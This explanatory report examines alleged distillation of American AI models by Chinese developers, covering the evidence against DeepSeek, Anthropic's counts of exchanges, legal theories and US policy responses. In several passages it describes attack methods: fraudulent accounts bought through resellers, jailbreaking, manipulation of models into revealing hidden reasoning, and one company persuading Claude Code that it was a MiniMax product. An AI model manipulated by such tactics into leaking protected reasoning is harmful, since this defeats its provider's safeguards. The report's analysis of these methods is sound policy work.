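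The letter contains new allegations based on OpenAI's internal review, though FDD describes it as new evidence. OpenAI has not released the account records, code or requests behind the allegations. Toner compared what the three leading American companies had disclosed by April 2026 and called Anthropic's report the most detailed. OpenAI disclosed more about a later case. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published in September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, explains in general terms what the operators did, and separately discusses how OpenAI attributed the campaign.

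OpenAI also has a commercial interest in restrictions on DeepSeek, which would remove a cheap competitor. But it is unlikely to have invented the central accusation, because it can see which accounts use its API and what they ask, and it made a specific claim about a named company's employees in writing to Congress. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation.

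### The government's list of models

The strongest official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies stated as fact that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

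The agencies may well have sources that OpenAI lacks, but their account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model from which it built R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, among them Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

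The most charitable explanation is that the agencies meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 without renaming them, and the later versions could have learned from some of the newer American models. If so, the list is mostly evidence about the updates. The list doesn't include o1, and the only listed models that the original R1 could have learned from are GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a "mini" model, none of which writes the long reasoning that made R1 notable.

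A newer report concerns a different DeepSeek model. In October 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. It cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). The original article, *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*, dates Astra's release to early September, and DeepSeek launched its upgraded V4.1-Flash on 17 October. If the report is right, DeepSeek collected Astra's outputs and trained on them within about six weeks. None of the three companies had commented when RYT9, a Thai news site, covered the report the next day.

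Together, this evidence makes deliberate collection likely, at least from 2025 onwards. But there is less evidence than the number of documents suggests, because later testimony and think-tank papers mostly cite OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's separate allegations about Claude instead of adding support for them. CNAS, for example, treats the companies' accusations as documented.

### Why a model may call itself ChatGPT

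Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models began with V3, before R1. Users noticed that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. When the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked it eight times what model it was, it answered "ChatGPT" five times. Many people took such answers as proof of distillation.

When a user asks a model what it is, it answers with the words its training has made most likely to follow that question, not from any inside knowledge of who made it. By 2024 the web held two years of ChatGPT conversations that people had pasted into forums, blogs and code repositories, and many contained some version of "I am ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI". A model pretrained on those pages will learn to answer the same way. Developers normally correct this during fine-tuning, with examples that give the right name, or with a standing instruction inserted before each conversation.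 If they do this carelessly, the model still gives the old answer.

This has happened to companies that nobody accuses of copying OpenAI. In December 2023 Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and the company had accidentally picked some up.

Deliberate distillation would produce the same behavior, so the question is how much more likely the behavior is with it than without it. Let $D$ mean that the developer collected ChatGPT's answers deliberately, and $M$ that the model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. By Bayes' rule,

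$$\frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(\text{not } D \mid M)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose that 60% of models trained on deliberately collected answers would make this mistake, and 40% of models trained only on recent web text would. These numbers are invented for illustration. With them, someone who saw the mistake should raise their estimate that the model was trained on deliberately collected answers only from 50% to 60%.

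The first number may even be the lower of the two, since a careful distiller can delete "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" from the collected answers. The three agencies report that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. They don't explain why, but one effect would be to keep Claude's name out of the answers. So a model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on another model's answers.

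A model that called itself Claude in 2024 was somewhat more suspicious than one that called itself ChatGPT, because far less of Claude's text was on the web. That difference shrinks as more people publish what Claude writes. Similarities in style have the same weakness as evidence. FDD mentions that after DeepSeek updated R1 in 2025, some developers accused it of copying Google's Gemini, but a model can also learn phrases that another model often uses from web pages.

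### DeepSeek's reply, and the question of o1

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper after peer review. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), its researchers wrote that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of these pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. But they said they had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. They also denied that R1 had learned by copying other models' reasoning examples, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*.

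DeepSeek's denial covers pretraining data and reasoning examples. It does not cover using OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data, which is part of what OpenAI alleged in 2025, or anything DeepSeek trained later. Both companies could therefore be telling the truth about most of what they have said. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so the reviewers had to take its statement largely on trust. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it was impossible to be completely sure. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough not to need OpenAI's examples.

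There are other reasons to doubt that R1's reasoning came from o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1 displays its reasoning traces in full, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. OpenAI's customers therefore did not receive the text that would have been most useful for training. R1-Zero also reasons nearly as well as R1 in mathematics, although DeepSeek trained it without any worked solutions to imitate.

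None of this rules the claim out. The Shanghai team that trained on o1's solutions in 2024 still collected long worked answers. Hidden traces can also leak. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. But that activity began about eighteen months after R1's release. OpenAI's 2025 statement to the House committee is more directly relevant, since it accused DeepSeek employees of extracting reasoning, but OpenAI did not say publicly which model they took it from, or when.

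If R1 was trained on o1's text, this most likely happened at the start, when DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, which it called "cold-start" data, before applying reinforcement learning. In the first version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had produced such examples in several ways, including rewriting R1-Zero's outputs in a readable form and prompting unnamed "models" for detailed answers that included checks of the work. A few thousand answers from o1 would have been cheap to buy and hard to notice among OpenAI's ordinary traffic. However, DeepSeek said in the same paper that o1's API was difficult to reach from mainland China, and it used OpenAI's published scores for the full version of o1 instead of testing it.

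OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs would show which models DeepSeek's employees queried, when, and what they asked for, but not what DeepSeek did with the answers. To find that out, someone outside the company would have to compare the logs with DeepSeek's training data, starting with the cold-start examples. Even proof of copying would not show how much R1 gained from it, and Toner told the Senate that it is unclear from public information how much distillation has helped Chinese developers in general.

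## What is known about the mass collection of closed models' answers?

By September 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 200 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to six Chinese AI developers, all of which release open models. This is strong evidence that leading open developers use closed models' answers, but much weaker evidence that they gain a lot from them, because nobody has published a measurement of how much any released model improved as a result.

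### The first three companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through proxy resellers, which hide who the end user is. An exchange presumably means one request and Claude's reply, though Anthropic did not define it.

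MiniMax had over 13 million of these exchanges, mostly about agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had a little over 150,000. Besides collecting reasoning and grades, it asked Claude for politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

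All three developers had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same people on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax expected the new model's answers to be more useful. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

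### Alibaba, and much larger counts

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a fourth company, Alibaba. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

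Anthropic has accused Alibaba and the electronics maker Xiaomi of distillation, which doesn't fit a common explanation of who distils. Before those accusations, Interconnected, a blog whose author had recently visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, argued that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled because they were independent companies short of good training data. China has no real equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and check such data. A laboratory inside a large technology company, such as Alibaba or Xiaomi, can draw on data from the company's other businesses, so it should need distillation much less.

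Anthropic made the accusation against Xiaomi in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also gives counts far larger than the earlier ones. The last column of the table converts exchanges to tokens using Lambert's proposed range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 |
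| Moonshot | February | not given | 3.4 million | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 288–720 |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 |
| Moonshot | September | May–July | 23 million | 230–575 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 |
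| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so its two counts should not be added. Without the June figure, the total is about 206 million exchanges. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a compilation the think tank published in October 2026, gives a lower total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, and about 49,000 accounts. It uses only the February and June disclosures, so it leaves out more than three-quarters of what Anthropic had reported by then.

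Anthropic also said in September that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all obtained Claude's normally hidden reasoning as well as its answers. The closed teacher's poor result in the agent experiments by Raoof and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about these campaigns.

The companies also used questions written by other people. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller and collect conversations. Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime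 or MiniMax's reseller.

### Google's report, and the replies from China

All seven developers that Anthropic has named are Chinese, but Google's experience suggests that the practice is more widespread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) attributes attempts to distil Gemini to researchers and private firms around the world, but names none of them. It describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google inferred from the variety of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

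The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations, and in June Alibaba answered neither Reuters nor the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed Tian Feng for the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

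In July China's commerce ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That may well be true, since Chinese open models are easy to learn from and anyone can download them. But it doesn't address the allegation that the Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect answers from a model they were not allowed to use.

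### How much text is that?

Writing in Interconnects about the February figures, Lambert tried to work out how much training text they represented. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges, so the range is

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion tokens}$$

That is roughly 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training and that a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo's would be quite reasonable.

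DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth the size of Olmo's set. Lambert thought a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing, and expected them to make a negligible difference to V4, the model DeepSeek was then preparing. This was reasonable given the February figure, but in two weeks of July DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges, which on the same assumption is 6 to 15 times the size of Olmo's set. Anthropic did not say which DeepSeek model the July exchanges were for.

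All these estimates depend on the average number of tokens per exchange, which only Anthropic knows. A long worked solution can run to 10,000 tokens, but MiniMax mostly wanted agentic coding tasks, where a single step may be one short command. If the average were 1,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo's set. That much data would still be useful, but not extraordinary.

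### Why volume says little about benefit

These counts come from the companies that sell the models. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these allegations and that the counts are lower bounds. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects and can link to a company. It can't count answers the same company collected from GPT or Gemini.

However, the counts of exchanges may overstate how much training data the companies collected. Zhipu had over 3 million exchanges with Claude in ten days of June, and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. When Moonshot forwarded customers' requests, it kept "at least a portion" of the exchanges, in Anthropic's words, so some of them may have served only to answer the customer. Resellers also mix different users' traffic, and some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. *America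 Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among the resellers' ordinary customers.

Even text that reaches a training set may not improve the model. Lambert says researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model unexpectedly worse, and that working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Much of what people call distillation is also data processing, in which a developer uses a great many of a model's tokens to refine existing material into a few good tokens, and several companies' models can do that work.

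A small number of exchanges can also teach a model a lot. In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, 10,000 examples helped a lot when reinforcement learning followed. By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were plenty to teach a narrow skill. The better reason to doubt that the exchanges mattered is that DeepSeek, unlike the small student models in those experiments, already had a strong model and good reinforcement learning of its own.

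The benefit of training on a closed model's answers depends heavily on the skill being trained and the timing. Lambert thought that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any other model at agentic work in February 2026, and so an unusually valuable teacher model for it, but expected the advantage to shrink within months. Developers already had plenty of good teacher models for mathematics. Lambert concluded that distillation was probably not crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training.

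Lambert thinks Chinese companies go to this trouble because buying answers is a way of buying computing power. A developer can generate training text with its own models, but this ties up chips that Chinese companies find hard to get. Getting into a closed model through a reseller is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. If Lambert is right, a company might collect answers on an enormous scale even when its own models could have written much of the same text more slowly.

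### Ordinary industrial use

Covert campaigns are only part of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Companies had written software to automate it and were using specialist workers to prepare the data.

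Much of this collection is fairly routine. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

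Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with help from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), the review found Chinese military researchers using closed models' outputs in much the same way to build small, specialised models that run on local computers.

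Neither review can show how common the practice is. Journalists who collect documents about distillation can learn that many organisations do it, but not what share of Chinese developers do or how much of their data comes from it. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) describes both its prevalence and its effect on competition with the United States as uncertain. The examples also mostly involve small models built for particular jobs and trained on answers from models that were no longer the best available. They are weak evidence about the few large models that determine the gap between open and closed models, and a company that used fake accounts to train one of those would be unlikely to describe it in a paper.

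### No measured improvement so far

Anthropic has said that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which is the closest anyone has come to linking a named campaign to a released model. Anthropic did not say how much of Claude's text went into each version, or how much it improved them. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train two copies of the same Qwen model, identical except that only one learned from Claude's text. Alibaba could do this, but outsiders don't have its data. Comparing one version of Qwen with the next wouldn't isolate the effect of Claude's text, because developers usually change many things between versions.

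Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved performance on coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. This makes it more plausible that the campaigns helped, but it doesn't show how much better the companies' models became than they would have been if trained on another model's answers.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published figures can't resolve the disagreement because they don't measure distillation's role in China's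 AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted.

The timing also leaves it unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. SCSP's compilation includes approximate scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5. Most of the narrowing therefore came before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has given dates, the earliest of which was in March 2026. Chinese developers may have been collecting answers from OpenAI's models by late 2024, but the gap had already been shrinking for a year. The smaller narrowing since November 2025 roughly coincides with the largest campaigns,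 but SCSP says that benchmark scores can't be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese companies' own engineering.

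## Can contracts, courts and governments stop it?

Contracts, courts and governments have not stopped distillation so far. Closed providers' terms forbid competitors from distilling their models, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. American law also gives providers a better case against fake accounts than against training on their models' outputs. The US government has accused six Chinese companies by name and threatened sanctions, but by mid-October 2026 it had not put any company on its export blacklist for distillation.

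### What the terms forbid, and whom they bind

The three big providers' clauses are similar. In the versions in force in 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's barred them from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and Google's terms for the Gemini API barred them from developing models that compete with its services. The exceptions were narrow. OpenAI let business customers fine-tune its own models through its service, and train models that mainly classify or organise data if they kept those models to themselves. Anthropic's commercial terms allowed exceptions that the company expressly approved.

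Whether distillation breaks a provider's terms depends a lot on the word "compete". A hospital that trains a small model on Claude's answers to sort its own letters is probably not competing with Anthropic, while a company that releases a general-purpose chatbot plainly is. Toner told the Senate that outside researchers commonly distil these models, and that people largely accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial rival. All three providers judged that the Chinese companies had broken their terms. American companies distil their rivals' models too. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to each other.

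To win a breach of contract claim, a provider must show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused the provider a loss. Agreement is hard to prove when a developer buys access through a proxy reseller, because the reseller opened the account, perhaps under a false name. The provider would need evidence that the reseller was acting for the developer, or that the developer's own staff used the accounts. Anthropic says it has evidence that DeepSeek's staff did so.

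Someone who finds a closed model's answers on the web has not agreed to its provider's terms. Suppose a programmer pastes a conversation with Claude into a public code repository, and a developer in another country downloads it and trains a model on it. The programmer agreed to Anthropic's terms, but the developer who trained the model did not. The conversations that SenseTime bought from data vendors are a less clear case. Anthropic might sue SenseTime for inducing the vendors to break their agreements, but it would have to show that SenseTime knew of those agreements and caused the breach.

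American courts have sometimes refused to enforce website terms that work like a private form of copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which collects public data from websites. One reason was that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. A provider that sued over answers it doesn't own could face the same objection, although other courts have enforced contracts that restrict copying.

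A provider that won in court would still have to prove its loss and collect the money. The distiller paid for its answers, so the provider's loss is mainly the future customers who choose the distiller's cheaper model. To estimate that loss, a court would need to know how much of the model's quality came from distillation, which nobody has measured. Collecting from a company with few assets outside China would also be difficult. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose than a start-up such as Moonshot.

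### Who owns the answers?

A copyright claim would let a provider sue people who never agreed to its terms, but it fails. Sokhansanj explains that copyright may protect the software code behind a model, but distillation copies only the model's answers. American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, so an answer is protected only if a person contributed enough to it. That person would usually be the customer, and OpenAI's 2025 terms assigned its own rights in the output to the customer anyway.

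Even if copyright protected the answers, a distiller could argue "fair use", a legal exception to copyright that AI companies have themselves relied on. Anthropic used this defence for training on books, and in June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could qualify. The court let the claims over pirated copies go ahead, and Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, as Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts. Patents are no more helpful, because a student model can learn from a teacher's answers without using any of the methods the teacher's developer has patented.

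Trade secret law looks more promising. It prohibits acquiring valuable information by improper means, such as misrepresentation, if a company takes reasonable steps to keep that information secret. But it does not forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Sokhansanj thinks a model's ordinary answers don't count as secret, since anyone with an account can get them.

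A provider might reply by citing *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance prices and let the public request individual quotes from it. A competitor used software to collect millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the trade secret claim to proceed because someone who takes enough public quotes may in effect have taken the secret database. A provider could similarly argue that 20 million answers from Claude reveal much of what makes it valuable, even if a single answer reveals nothing secret.

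Sokhansanj thinks this applies the case too broadly. Compulife's quotes came from a proprietary database that already existed, and Compulife also alleged that the defendants had copied its code. A language model generates its answers on request, and even 20 million of them do not contain its parameters.

Toner considers the claim stronger. She thinks distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. For the detailed legal questions, she cites a 2025 article on generative AI by the trade secret scholar Camilla Hrdy. The argument is strongest where a closed developer trained its model on text written by an earlier version, because a distiller who collects similar text may end up with much the same dataset.

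The trade secret claim has also become stronger since Sokhansanj assessed it in July 2026. He wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that distillers had obtained it. Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a secret much better than an ordinary answer, because providers withhold it even from paying customers. A court would still have to decide whether new reasoning that a model writes for each question is the provider's secret, and the provider might have to reveal in evidence how it protects the text.

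### Fake accounts and the law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, covers people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A provider does not need to own its model's answers to sue under the Act, but it usually has to show at least $5,000 of losses in a year, which can include the cost of investigating an intrusion.

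Breaking the terms of service alone does not violate US anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers has broken a contract but not the anti-hacking law.

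A customer who uses a false identity is in a weaker position. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who extracted protected records from a state website. The website was open to the public, but they got past its identity check by entering other people's credentials. A company that returns under another name after a provider bans it is doing something similar.

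The comparison is imperfect because the state website's check protected other people's records, while a provider sells API answers to almost anyone who pays, and a distiller receives answers to its own questions. A defendant could argue that giving a false name on a registration form isn't breaking through a barrier. A provider would have the strongest case if it had banned a particular company, told the company so, and could prove that the same people came back through accounts in other names.

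Two lawyers who disagree about how harshly the government should punish Chinese developers agree that this is the better charge. Sokhansanj calls it more promising than trade secret law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a March 2026 argument for sanctions, says it may fit more directly because the companies deliberately used fraudulent credentials. It adds that indictments of people in China would be difficult to enforce under any law.

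These theories remain largely untested. In May 2026 Fudan University's article found no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property. The closest lawsuit that Sokhansanj cites included a trade secret claim over "jailbreaking", which means wording a request to get around a model's restrictions. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

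### Warnings without penalties

A government can act against a foreign company without settling who owns a model's answers. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that suppliers may not send controlled American technology to without a licence. According to Just Security, officials can add a company with only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted or is likely to act against US national security or foreign policy interests.

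The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Digital Policy Alert summarises in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns using proxy accounts and jailbreaking. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also described legitimate distillation as a vital part of creating open models.

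The memorandum promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It promised only to "explore a range of measures" for punishment, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

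Antitrust law hindered even the promised coordination, because competitors who exchange information risk breaking it. Just Security notes that in April the companies were sharing little about distillation for this reason. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow exchanges about attacks are lawful, as the agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014. Sokhansanj also favours an explicit antitrust exemption.

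The government's language hardened in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). He also said the government was finding American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

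In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) in their joint advisory, which carries no penalties. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms.

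The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, a much stronger claim than the public evidence supports. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, thinks stopping these campaigns "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress."

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the executive branch had not put anyone on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. A week later, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a new proposal in Congress for NIST, the federal standards agency, to help companies defend themselves.

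The most forceful measure since then is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that computing power entirely, it expects to need a year or more between major releases instead of its usual six months, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may also make distillation more attractive to companies left with fewer chips, if Lambert is right that buying answers is a way of buying computing power.

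### What the House bill would do

The main proposal for penalties is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. According to The Lobby's tracker page for the bill (2026), the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, and the full House vote is still pending.

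The text as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another AI model, where the querying meets any one of these conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid the use of outputs to train another model.

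Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from evidence such as their volume, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matched another model's development. Anthropic used timing as evidence against MiniMax.

The third condition goes much further than the hacking law. A foreign company could register under its own name, pay in full, and still count as an attacker because it trained a model on the answers. A provider could also widen the definition by rewriting its terms. The bill protects only American-owned closed models. Any foreign company could count as an attacker, including a French open developer as well as a Chinese one, but an American distiller would not face the bill's sanctions. Because the definition refers to "querying", it probably would not cover a developer that only downloads conversations from the web.

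If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to determine who carried out such attacks and which foreign resellers supplied the accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress. A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze attackers' property in the United States. As introduced, the bill requires the vote only for companies that officials identify after the first assessment, so the campaigns already known in 2026 would not by themselves require a vote.

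The Just Security article defends this discretion because a president can bargain with a company by offering to postpone or withdraw a penalty, which would be impossible if the penalty were automatic. It also argues that the assessment would be valuable in itself, because the public record doesn't show how much any particular developer depends on distillation. The article suggests that Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the distillation bill and put the companies involved on the Entity List.

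### Would sanctions change anyone's behavior?

An article in Just Security argues that a company now gains a lot from distillation and risks almost nothing. When providers ban accounts, resellers replace them within hours. The article therefore proposes that the government increase the penalties in stages and state at each stage what a company must do to have the penalty lifted.

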